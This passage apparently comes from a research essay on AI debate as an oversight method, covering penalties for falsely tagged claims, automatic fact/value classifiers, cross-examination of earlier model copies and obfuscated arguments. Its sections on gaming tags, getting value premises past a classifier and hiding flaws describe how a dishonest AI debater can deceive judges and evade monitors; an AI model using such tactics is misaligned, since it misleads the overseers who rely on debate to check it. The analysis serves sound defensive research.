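A scale without fixed boundaries gives judges wide discretion. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the column about the wrestling coach was fact. In 1986, in the school superintendent's suit over the same column, it applied the four *Ollman* factors and ruled that the column was opinion. It thought the first two factors pointed toward fact, but the sports page and a caption with the writer's initials outweighed them. In the coach's case at the U.S. Supreme Court, two dissenting justices accepted the majority's rule almost entirely but reached the opposite result. They thought the columnist was obviously guessing, because he had not attended the court hearing and used words such as "apparently".

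The pleading rule divides judges in the same way. Justice David Souter wrote the *Twombly* opinion and then dissented in *Iqbal* (*Justice Souter and the Civil Rules*, 2010). According to the ABA Journal's *Souter Dissent Backs ‘Little Green Men’ Standard for Inadequate Pleadings*, he thought judges should credit every allegation except those that defy reality, such as claims about little green men or time travel.

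Clermont and Yeazell (2010), in *Inventing Tests, Destabilizing Systems*, complained that the two decisions had put a "foggy test" at the start of every lawsuit. Cooper, in the Wake Forest Law Review, reports a common criticism that *Iqbal* is subjective and gives judges too much discretion. Cooper compares its effects with those of the 1983 version of Rule 11, which provided for sanctions against lawyers who filed unfounded papers. Both led to a mass of litigation about what the rule meant. Debaters could likewise spend their turns arguing about tags and have little space left for the triage tool.

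The distinction between facts and conclusions has also long caused trouble. Before 1938, many American courts required plaintiffs to plead facts and not conclusions, and the reformers who wrote the modern federal rules wanted to escape that technical system. *Twiqbal*, an overview of a California Law Review symposium held fifteen years after *Iqbal*, describes two professors' account of how Charles Clark, the main author of the 1938 rule, might have seen the distinction's return. He might have objected to it, but he also liked giving judges flexibility.

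The evidence from practice is less alarming than the criticism. A memo on the U.S. Courts website reviewed early decisions after *Iqbal* and found that appeals courts were applying it carefully and case by case. Some judges who dismissed complaints noted that the complaints would also have failed under the older rules. This suggests experienced judges can apply a vague test with restraint, though the memo doesn't measure how often two judges would agree on the same allegation.

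Unlike a court, a debate judge has no body of precedent. The D.C. Circuit argued that announced standards and published decisions make rulings on fact and opinion more predictable. Debate organizers could supply something similar, such as a few dozen decided examples with reasons, and measure whether judges who read them rule more consistently.

### When a false tag pays

The *Papasan* remedy would not deter a dishonest debater. When a court sets aside a plaintiff's conclusion, the plaintiff loses only the benefit of that conclusion and so risks little by trying. The tagging rule adds a penalty, and how well it deters depends on the penalty's size.

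Suppose that an undetected false tag adds *g* to a debater's chance of winning, a detected one subtracts *l*, and the probability of detection is *p*. On average, a false tag changes the debater's chance of winning by (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*, so it helps the debater when *p* is less than *g*/(*g* + *l*). The numbers below are illustrations, since nobody has measured these quantities in AI debates.

| Situation | *g* | *l* | Detection needed to deter |
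|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false tag | 0.10 | 0.30 | above 0.25 |
| The tag hides the decisive premise | 0.30 | 0.30 | above 0.50 |
| The debater has only a 10% chance of winning anyway | 0.10 | 0.10 | above 0.50 |
| No penalty beyond losing the tag | 0.10 | 0 | certain detection |

The third row matters because a debater with a weak case has the most reason to cheat and the least to lose, since a penalty can't take away more than its remaining chance of winning. The developers could avoid this limit by subtracting the penalty from the model's training reward, whatever the result of the debate.

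A detection rate of 0.25 is harder to reach than it sounds because the opponent has to notice and challenge the false tag, and then the judge has to rule correctly. If Debater B challenges 40% of false tags and the judge upholds 60% of those challenges, *p* is 0.24 and false tagging still benefits Debater A slightly. A dishonest debater can also lower *p* by using more false tags than the opponent has room to challenge. If A uses eight and B can contest only two, even a perfect judge will catch only a quarter of them. B can limit the damage by contesting the two that matter most to A's conclusion.

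Penalties will also fall on honest debaters. Suppose an honest debater tags 20 claims correctly, the opponent challenges a fifth of them, and the judge wrongly upholds one in ten of those challenges. Each claim then has a 2% chance of bringing a wrongful penalty. If the claims are independent, the chance of at least one such penalty is about 33%. If penalties add up, at 0.30 each, the expected loss is 20 × 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.12. That is more than the 0.10 a debater gains from an ordinary false tag that nobody detects.

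If both debaters make 20 claims and face the same risk, these losses cancel out on average, although they make the result more random. But the rule rewards saying less. An honest debater who splits mixed claims may need 20 tags where a vaguer opponent needs ten, and the opponent expects to lose only 0.06. Increasing the penalty makes this worse. With *l* at 0.40, detection above 0.20 is enough for deterrence, but the honest debater's expected loss rises to 0.16.

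Some false tags will be honest mistakes. A gentler rule would let a debater correct a first false tag without penalty and penalize only a refusal to correct it or a repetition. But this rule would also let a dishonest debater try one false tag without risk.

### Ways to game the tags

Because debate is zero-sum, a penalty for one side helps the other, which gives debaters a reason to make baseless challenges. With the same numbers, a baseless challenge has a one-in-ten chance of gaining the challenger 0.30, or 0.03 on average. To deter it, the penalty for a failed challenge must exceed about 0.033. A penalty of 0.04 would be enough and would barely affect sincere challengers, who would still gain about 0.16 on average if the judge upheld 60% of correct challenges.

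The charge doesn't restore the space the honest debater uses to reply. In a debate like those of Carro and colleagues, with about 600 words a side, four 40-word replies would use more than a quarter of the honest debater's words. The judge could save most of this space by asking for a reply only when inclined to uphold the challenge.

A single tag can cover several claims. Debater A might write, "The tool raises 600 more false alarms than the nurses, which is more than a hospital can safely accept," and tag the sentence as fact. If B challenges it, A can defend the first half. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Milkovich*, showed how to deal with such sentences. In his invented example, a speaker says that Jones's brother once lied, that Jones claims to be 25 but looks 16, and that Jones probably lied about his age. Brennan counted at least six statements in the remark and considered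 separately which of them could support a lawsuit. A judge ruling on tags should likewise rule on each part of a sentence, and treat the whole sentence as falsely tagged if any part is.

A claim can be correctly tagged "fact" and still imply a value judgment. "The tool raises three times as many false alarms as the nurses" is true, but a judge may still infer that this is too many. A debater can also attribute the value judgment to someone else, as the columnists did with their anonymous professor. "Emergency doctors consider this error rate unsafe" is a factual claim about doctors, but a judge could easily treat it as proof that the rate is unsafe.

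The judge has to look at the whole argument to catch a missing value premise, because each individual tag is correct. If A concludes that the hospital ought to reject the tool and every supporting claim is tagged "fact", then by Hume's rule a value premise is missing. The judge can ask A to supply and tag it before giving the conclusion any weight. Tags make this check simple enough for a weak judge or for software. A dishonest debater's best reply is to supply the missing premise but falsely tag it "fact", which gives B a specific sentence to challenge.

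**Facts tagged as values.** A debater with a weak factual claim may prefer to call it a value, since nobody asks for evidence of a value. The judge can reject the tag when the claim is testable, as with Debater B's prediction about staff. Implied facts are harder to catch. "I would never trust this tool with my own family" expresses an attitude, but it also suggests that Debater A knows of failures that were not reported in the trial.

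Defamation law has an example of the same problem. Someone who says only "I think he must be an alcoholic" about a neighbor seems to know something damaging. If the speaker adds that he has seen the neighbor only twice in six months, sitting in his backyard with a radio and a drink, the listener can see how little the opinion rests on. A tagging rule could similarly require debaters to list and tag each fact behind a value claim.

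Debaters would probably respond to any of these rules by looking for a new label. Parker (2009), in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co*, quotes two legal writers who say that after the Supreme Court refused to give "opinion" special protection, media lawyers replaced the word with "rhetorical hyperbole" in their briefs. According to these writers, most courts reached the results they probably would have reached before.

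## Sorting normative from descriptive statements automatically

A penalty for false tags deters a debater only if someone notices them, and an opponent limited to a few hundred words can challenge only a few. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, could check every claim in a debate with very little computation. A model judge could read the classifier's labels along with the transcript.

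One use of the classifier is to check the debaters' tags. It labels each claim as fact or value without seeing the debater's tag, and flags the claim if the two differ. If Debater A tags "the tool is not safe enough" as fact and the classifier labels it a value, the judge examines that sentence before giving it any weight.

A classifier could also look for value premises that a debater never stated. This is harder because the classifier has to identify which claims support the conclusion, then detect when a recommendation is supported only by factual claims.

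Both tasks belong to argument mining, the field concerned with extracting the structure of arguments from text. Researchers usually write definitions and have people label a collection of texts. They then train a program on most of the labeled texts and test it on the rest. With recent language models, they can skip the training and put the definitions in a prompt.

### Public comments on debt collection

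Park and Cardie's *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments* describes 731 public comments on rules that a US agency proposed for debt collectors. Two annotators independently labeled each comment, and a third resolved their disagreements. The labeled corpus has 4,931 units, each a sentence or clause assigned to one of five types. In *Argument Mining with Structured SVMs and RNNs*, Niculae, Park and Cardie (2017) trained several classifiers on the corpus and tested them on 150 of its comments.

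Each type has its own F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the program's labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the program finds). A perfect score is 100.

| Type | What it covers | Units | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Judgments that don't propose a specific action | 2,182 (44%) | 76.4 |
| Testimony | The writer's own experience or situation | 1,117 (23%) | 75.8 |
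| Policy | Proposals for a specific action | 815 (17%) | 78.7 |
| Fact | Other claims that existing evidence could verify | 785 (16%) | 42.5 |
| Reference | Citations and links | 32 (1%) | 100 |

The best classifier averaged 73.5 across the five types, but that figure overstates its performance. The average weights every type equally, and the test contained only one reference, which the classifier got right. Without the reference type, the average falls to about 67.

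The low score for facts matters most for debate. The most common error was labeling a fact as a value, which would flag an honest claim in a debate. One commenter reported that the excuse debtors use most often is "I didn't receive the letter". Niculae and colleagues suggest that the pronouns in the quotation led some of the classifiers to classify the sentence as subjective. A debater's quotation of a nurse's account of a missed patient might be mislabeled for the same reason.

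Subjective language is a poor sign of a value judgment. For example, Debater A's premise that one missed patient is no worse than 30 false alarms is a value judgment, but its wording is calm and impersonal.

The annotators also disagreed with each other about types. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 64.8%, where 100% is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They often disagreed over whether a unit was a value or a fact, usually because it was both. For example, one commenter called it "unfortunate" that some people "are allowed to deny due process", and the annotators had to guess whether the writer mainly wanted to express a feeling or state a fact. Park and Cardie note that smaller units would solve this but would make the text harder for software to divide. The tagging rule avoids much of this difficulty because debaters split their own mixed claims.

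Later programs did better. In *Argument Mining using BERT and Self-Attention based Embeddings*, Srivastava, Bhatnagar and Goel (2023) report a score of 0.81 out of 1 for their program at labeling types, and list another system at 0.86. They give one figure for all types together, so this doesn't show whether facts were still the weak point. In *Argument Mining with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq (2025) trained eight open-weight language models on this collection and two others, and improved on earlier results in every task.

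### Finding a premise that nobody stated

Finding which claims support which was much harder than labeling them. The best F1 for these links was 26.7 in Niculae and colleagues' experiments and 34 among the systems Srivastava and colleagues compared. Cabessa and colleagues improved link detection too, but better link detection would not be enough to find missing value premises, because the Cornell scheme has no way to mark them.

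Niculae and colleagues ranked types of claim from most to least objective. In one version of their program, a claim could support only equally or less objective claims. A fact could therefore support a value judgment without any value premise. Park and Cardie likewise count a value judgment as adequately supported once the writer gives one explicit reason for it.

By these standards, "the tool raises 600 more false alarms than the nurses" adequately supports "the tool is not safe enough". The standards are suited to helping citizens write comments that an agency can evaluate, but a debate judge needs a program that flags any value or policy claim supported only by facts.

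### Labels on Reddit posts

In a more recent study, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested whether language models and people find the same replies persuasive on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and acknowledge replies that change their minds. They had GPT-5.1 label each post as a claim of fact, value or policy to see whether the topic made a difference. It didn't, but their checks on the labels show how well a current model can sort claims this way.

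They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items to which two labelers give the same label, and *p*ₑ is the share expected to match by chance. A kappa of 1 means the labelers agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict.

| Labelers | Posts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people from the research team | 100 | 0.450 |
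| GPT-5.1 and one of these people | 100 | 0.454 |
| GPT-5.1 and the other person | 100 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2, another language model | All | 0.751 |

GPT-5.1 labeled 45% of the posts as value, 28% as fact and 27% as policy. If both people had used the labels in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 35% of posts by chance. A kappa of 0.450 would then mean they agreed on about 64% of posts. By the same calculation, the two models agreed on about 84%.

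Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 performs within the range of human variation. That standard is reasonable for a study of forum topics but weak for a debate judge, because two members of the same team, using three simple categories, disagreed about roughly a third of the posts. Those posts have no agreed answer to score the model against. The sample was also only 100 posts, so a rough margin of error puts the human kappa anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6.

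The higher agreement between the two models doesn't show that they are more accurate than people. Two models that mislabel the same 30 claims out of 100 agree perfectly. Models could easily share errors, since they learn from similar text and may follow the same instructions. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, eight models judged which replies would change a poster's mind. Their kappa with the posters' actual reactions ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, while the kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, so even the two models that agreed least with each other agreed more than any model did with the posters.

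A classifier's instructions can also cause errors. The prompt for GPT-5.1 gives two examples of factual claims, "GMO foods are harmful to human health" and "Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers". Evidence can settle much of the dispute about both. But if self-driving cars killed fewer passengers and injured more cyclists, calling them "safer" would require a judgment about how to weigh the two harms, as in the triage debate. A classifier that followed this example would probably accept Debater A's "fact" tag on "the tool is not safe enough", and a second classifier with the same prompt would probably agree.

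To measure a classifier's accuracy, researchers need claims whose correct labels they already know. They could write pairs that differ only in the value judgment, such as "the tool missed 40 urgent patients" and "the tool missed too many urgent patients". Such pairs would leave out claims that mix fact and value in ways careful people dispute, such as "the nurses are more accurate". Labeling those claims "unclear" would be more honest than forcing a choice between normative and descriptive, and the judge could ask the debater to rewrite them.

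### Questions about what is likely and what should happen

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respond differently to descriptive and normative questions. They wrote 697 scenarios in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each scenario describes two people with identical qualifications who differ in race, gender, class or age, often in several of these. A model answers one question about what is likely to happen to them and another about what should happen.

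Bhargava and colleagues count equal treatment as the right answer to the normative question, though they acknowledge that some theories of justice support favoring the disadvantaged person. A model may reasonably predict discrimination in answer to the descriptive question. Their score is the share of equal answers to normative questions minus the share of equal answers to descriptive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people equally in 79% of its normative answers and about 24% of its descriptive ones, for a score of 0.55, the highest of six models. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, meaning it gave equal answers more often to descriptive questions than to normative ones.

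GPT-5.5's result doesn't prove that it confuses the two questions. In some scenarios, the normative prompt required the model to choose one person, which discouraged equal answers. Without that requirement, its score rose to 0.02. A model may also decline to predict discrimination out of caution.

The researchers then removed cue words from a simplified prompt, using 20 scenarios in each of six areas. Removing "should" from the normative question changed every model's average score by less than 0.03. The prompt still described the model as the sole decision maker, which was evidently enough to mark the question as normative. Removing "likely" from the descriptive question lowered scores more, even though the words "In the real world" remained. The score of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 0.51 to 0.06 because it began to give equal answers to questions meant as requests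 for predictions.

The benchmark tests how models answer questions and doesn't require them to classify claims. A model could respond correctly to "who should get the job?" and still accept "not safe enough" as a fact. But the cue-word results suggest that a language model can recognize a normative question from its context when the obvious word is missing, which is a reason to show a classifier the whole debate rather than isolated sentences.

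In the same study, all six models favored the person listed first when the prompt forced a choice between equally qualified people. A model asked which of two debaters has relabeled a premise might have a similar bias, so any judge that compares two debaters should do so twice, with the order reversed the second time.

The study also shows that models and people can agree almost perfectly when a label is concrete. When a model sorted the answers by which person, if either, got the better outcome, its kappa with a human annotator was 0.978, more than twice the kappa between the two people who sorted Reddit posts into fact, value and policy. This suggests that a narrow question, such as "does this sentence say how much of something is too much?", would give more consistent labels than "is this a fact or a value?"

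### How many flags would be right

Even a fairly good classifier can be wrong in most of its flags, because relabeled premises are rare. Suppose a debate contains 40 claims tagged as fact, four of which are relabeled value premises. The classifier catches 80% of the relabeled premises and wrongly flags 10% of the other claims. On average, it will flag 3.2 of the four relabeled premises and 3.6 of the other 36 claims, so only 47% of its flags will be right.

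| Relabeled, of 40 claims | Honest claims wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 47% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 30% |
| 4 | 5% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 4 | 1% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 90% |
| 18 | 10% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 87% |

The last row shows why a score on a collection like Cornell's can mislead. If 45% of the claims are value claims, 87% of the same classifier's flags are correct. Developers would have to cut wrong flags to about 1% of honest claims to reach 87% in a debate where only one claim in ten is relabeled.

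If every flag brought an automatic penalty, more than half of the penalties in the first case would fall on correct tags. Flags are more useful for choosing which claims a judge should check. A judge who examined the seven or so flagged claims, instead of all 40, would still see about three of the four relabeled premises. But the judge might then assume that the unflagged claims are tagged correctly. If the classifier misses the premise that one missed patient is no worse than 30 false alarms, catching the other three may not change the verdict.

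False flags will also be more common in some debates than in others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared human and AI debates on 60 topics, using a language model to score each argument on ten broad values, such as security and achievement. They found that AI debates are full of appeals to values. These debates drew on at least as many of the ten values as human debates did, and single turns appealed to more of them. Most of these appeals are harmless in a factual claim. For example, "The tool misses 20 fewer urgent patients" appeals to security, and the trial data fully support it. A classifier that reacted to any mention of harm or safety would flag a large share of the honest claims in a medical debate, so developers would have to measure its error rates on debates about the subjects it will be used on.

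### Getting a value premise past the classifier

The simplest way to hide a value judgment from a classifier is to avoid the words it associates with values. Eidelman and Grom (2019), in *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking*, show how a system can come to depend on such words. They wanted to sort objections to proposed regulations into types such as "burdensome" and "lacks flexibility". Experts chose key words and phrases, and the researchers used rules based on them to label about 1.8 million sentences, then trained classifiers on the results. A classifier trained this way also learns the gaps in the rules, so it might recognize "overly harsh" or "too prescriptive" but miss the same complaint in neutral language.

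The word "should" is a poor cue for normative statements even when nobody is trying to deceive. "The results should arrive on Tuesday" is a prediction. Language models also use the word less than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counted words of obligation such as "should", "must" and "have to" in student essays and in essays that GPT-4o wrote on the same topics. The students used 52.9 per 10,000 words and GPT-4o used 25.3. At GPT-4o's rate, a debater who writes 600 words would use one or two. A detector built on human writing would therefore find fewer cues in an AI debate, even if neither debater tried to avoid them.

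A debater can also turn a judgment into a noun. In "Because of the tool's safety deficit, 900 patients received false alarms", the phrase "safety deficit" presupposes the disputed judgment, while the main claim, about false alarms, is true. This would work well against a classifier that gives each claim one label based on its main point, as Chen and colleagues' prompt does for whole posts. As with tags, the defense is to label the parts separately. Another model could first rewrite the sentence as "the tool is not safe enough" and "900 patients received false alarms", and the classifier would label each. Debaters wouldn't have to write anything extra, but a careless rewrite could add a value judgment that an honest debater never made.

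A value premise can also pass as a fact when it is phrased as a prediction. To check "Adopting the tool will do more harm than good" after a year, the hospital would still have to weigh missed patients against false alarms. The prompt for the Reddit posts counts predictions as facts, while Park and Cardie exclude them because no evidence can verify them when the writer makes them. In a debate, it would be better to accept a prediction as a fact only if the debater names the measurement that would confirm it. The debater could meet this standard by replacing "more harm than good" with "The tool will miss fewer than 50 urgent patients in the next 1,000."

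A debater with access to the classifier, or to a similar model, can reword a claim until it passes. If each version had an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one of five versions would pass 67% of the time, and at least one of ten would pass 89% of the time. Similar versions will often fail together, which lowers these figures, but a debater that learns from each failure can raise them.

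Hiding the classifier from a debater does not remove the pressure to evade it. If flags reduce the debater's reward during training, the training will favor wording that escapes them. Developers could remove this pressure by keeping the classifier out of training and using it only to audit finished debates, but it would then do nothing during training to discourage debaters from presenting value premises as facts.

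People need to read some of the claims the classifier doesn't flag, because the flags alone can't show how many relabeled premises it misses. In the example with 40 claims, about one unflagged claim in 40 is a relabeled premise, so auditors would have to read about 400 unflagged claims to find ten.

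## Cross-examination that holds a debater to one meaning

A classifier has only the debater's words to work from, and they may be ambiguous. "Not safe enough" could refer to missed patients, false alarms or both, and a dishonest debater benefits from leaving this unclear. The opponent can ask which is meant, but a debater who anticipates the attack will choose whichever meaning defeats it. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask an earlier copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate continued.

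### The OpenAI experiments

A team at OpenAI developed this method in the second half of 2019, after its debates between people kept going wrong. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between two people who understood a physics problem, before a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, and one was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

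Free-form written debates didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team then introduced rounds in which each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim.

In the narrower rounds, a dishonest debater could still switch between two meanings of a term. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would, but there is no such increase. The debater could use whichever meaning of "the iceberg" protected the step under attack. An honest debater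 limited to 250 characters per argument could not reliably explain the switch to the judge.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the remedy with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater claims that there are five, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The trick depends on the word "between". The second count is right only if "between" includes 5, and then the debater has counted 5 twice. Otherwise, only 7 is left in the second group.

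Cross-examination works as follows.

1. The honest debater picks an earlier statement by the opponent and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the opponent, as it was just after making that statement, answers in at most 200 characters.
3. The honest debater reads the answer and decides which part of the argument to attack.
4. The honest debater can then quote the question and answer to the judge in place of an argument.

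In the example, the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater attacks the second count. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition. The copy can't pick the safer answer because it doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack.

If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. If a copy refuses to commit to an answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question or quote the refusal, and can object if the opponent later relies on the point. The judge reads only the answers a debater quotes, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time.

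Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer takes the debate back to the relevant round. The opponent commits to that answer, and they replay from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back.

The other substitute uses teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. If a debater suspects the opponent of changing a meaning, the opponent's partner reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question as the opponent. The accuser's partner then sees both answers and wins the debate by correctly guessing who wrote which. The researchers had not tested this version. A reader pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any side with less than a 50% chance of winning should make the accusation.

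The original idea is easy to carry out with language models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that developers can run several copies of a model or remove the earlier debate messages from its context. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a statement is true or false.

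### Why the theory favors cross-examination

In the original theory, debate could settle any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends this to NEXP. That class includes problems whose correct answers have proofs that are far too long for a judge to read but that a computer could check given an enormous amount of time.

Even one stage of such a proof may be too long for the judge to check. Without cross-examination, a dishonest debater can describe each stage vaguely and fill in the details later. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask copies of the opponent from earlier in the debate for single details, as if looking them up in a proof that the opponent had to write in advance. The debaters can then narrow their dispute to one step that the judge can check. This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

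### What "not safe enough" means under questioning

Relabeling a value premise as a fact can depend on the same kind of switch in meaning. Suppose that in the triage debate, Debater B asks how "the tool is not safe enough" can be a fact. Debater A replies that the tool misses more urgent patients than the nurses do, which anyone can check. B points out that the tool missed 40 and the nurses missed 60. A then says that the real danger is false alarms, and that 900 are too many. A has defended the "fact" tag with the first meaning, which is factual but false, and the conclusion with the second, which is a value judgment.

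In cross-examination, B questions a copy of A taken from just after A made the original statement. B asks whether "not safe enough" means that the tool misses more urgent patients than the nurses do or that it raises too many false alarms.

| The copy's answer | Debater B's next move |
|---|---|
| It misses more urgent patients | Cite the trial, in which the tool missed 40 and the nurses 60 |
| It raises too many false alarms | Challenge the "fact" tag and ask how many would be acceptable |
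| Both, or neither | Ask whether a tool that misses fewer patients than the nurses could still be unsafe, and quote any refusal to answer |

The second answer helps the judge most because it leads to the premise the debaters dispute, that one missed patient is worse than 30 false alarms.

A well-prepared debater can avoid all three replies. Every copy of A could say that "not safe enough" means "raises more false alarms than the nurses", which is factual, true and consistent. The argument then lacks the value premise needed to get from that fact to the recommendation, and B still has to point this out. Every copy could also insist that safety is a technical matter and that the sentence is a fact. Copies of a model share its training, so a model that has learned to present value claims as facts may do so every time. Cross-examination would miss this error because it detects only changes of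 meaning.

Honest debaters can also look inconsistent. If A asks copies of B whether the tool is "dangerous", some may say yes because it missed 40 urgent patients, and others may say no because the nurses missed more. Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If an honest debater gives an awkward answer 5% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one about 40% of the time. The judge should see all ten answers, since one awkward answer among ten is much weaker evidence of a trick than an even split.

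Barnes and colleagues also worried that training could be unstable, because they suspected that the game has no equilibrium. A debater gains by agreeing with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model.

### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Fixing the meaning of every claim doesn't help if neither debater can find the false one. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

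One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Splitting the ranges again only repeats the problem. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can claim that there must be an error somewhere in the honest debater's proof that the quick test works, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

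Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, but they could construct less obvious ones for every physics question they had been studying. Their method starts with a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then supports each step the same way. After many repetitions, almost every step is true and nobody knows where the false one is.

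Barnes had already run into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was fairly sure the dishonest side's argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong, because its conclusion would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but could not find the faulty step.

This greatly weakens the NEXP result. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with that power.

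Debater A could bury a value premise in the same way inside a 200-step calculation that gives the tool and the nurses each a "harm score", and copies of A might explain every step consistently. But B knows the calculation must weigh missed patients against false alarms somewhere, and can work out that weight by rerunning the calculation with fewer false alarms for the tool. Suppose harms add up and the two scores become equal when the tool's false alarms fall from 900 to 700. The calculation then counts one missed patient as equal to 20 false alarms, and B can challenge that number without finding the step that contains it.

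### What later protocols change

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscated arguments by making one debater write out the whole argument. The other debater names a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. This works when the whole argument is short enough to write out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for longer arguments. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true, and the prover gains little because it can't identify a badly wrong estimate.

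However, an honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning that small errors in its subclaims are unlikely to overturn its conclusion. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes admired the technical work but thought the protocol did not solve the original examples. The protocol excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

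There is little evidence yet on whether models can learn to play this game. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on reading questions. The provers' subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

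The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* lets the second debater either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a random subclaim to examine. Suppose the first debater says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers the debater counts as support must then be wrong or irrelevant, so a random pick has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. If the first debater instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single error would reverse the majority, and the second debater can win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

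If the argument has three layers of this kind, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, and about 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can only ask human judges questions and receive their answers.

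These guarantees don't protect a judge from relabeling. They assume that people judge the last subclaim correctly. The October protocol also assumes that people can easily verify whether a set of subclaims settles the claim above it, and Debater A would cheat there. If A supports "the hospital should reject the tool" with only the trial's figures, every subclaim that B samples will be true, so A wins unless someone notices the missing value premise. When a reader asked about judges with a systematic bias, Irving replied that such a bias can make the result unsafe whichever debate protocol is used.

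A debater can also mislead by choosing which true claims to make. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically that a debater under cross-examination can distort its reports slightly and still win, while revealing more in each round about a matter outside the debate. They limit this strategy by adding a check for deviations that persist across rounds. The check would not necessarily stop Debater A from mentioning the 900 false alarms in every round and always omitting the 40 missed patients.

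### When a judge can check only a few claims

A judge could also verify some of the debaters' claims independently, but a 2026 experiment found that a few checks can do harm. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and prepared 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, read the relevant description and debated each question three times, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, which had not read the description, could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a claim, and that copy could answer only "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

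Two judges evaluated the same 318 debates, one as large as the debaters (70 billion parameters) and one much smaller (8 billion). The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 21.4% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 26.1% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| 20 | Not tested | 0% (39 debates) |

The large judge's losses rose from about 6 debates to 30 when it could ask two questions. The small judge's losses also rose at one and five questions, but differences of that size could be chance. The perfect score at twenty questions doesn't show that twenty are better than none, since a judge with a 2% error rate would still get all 39 debates right about 45% of the time.

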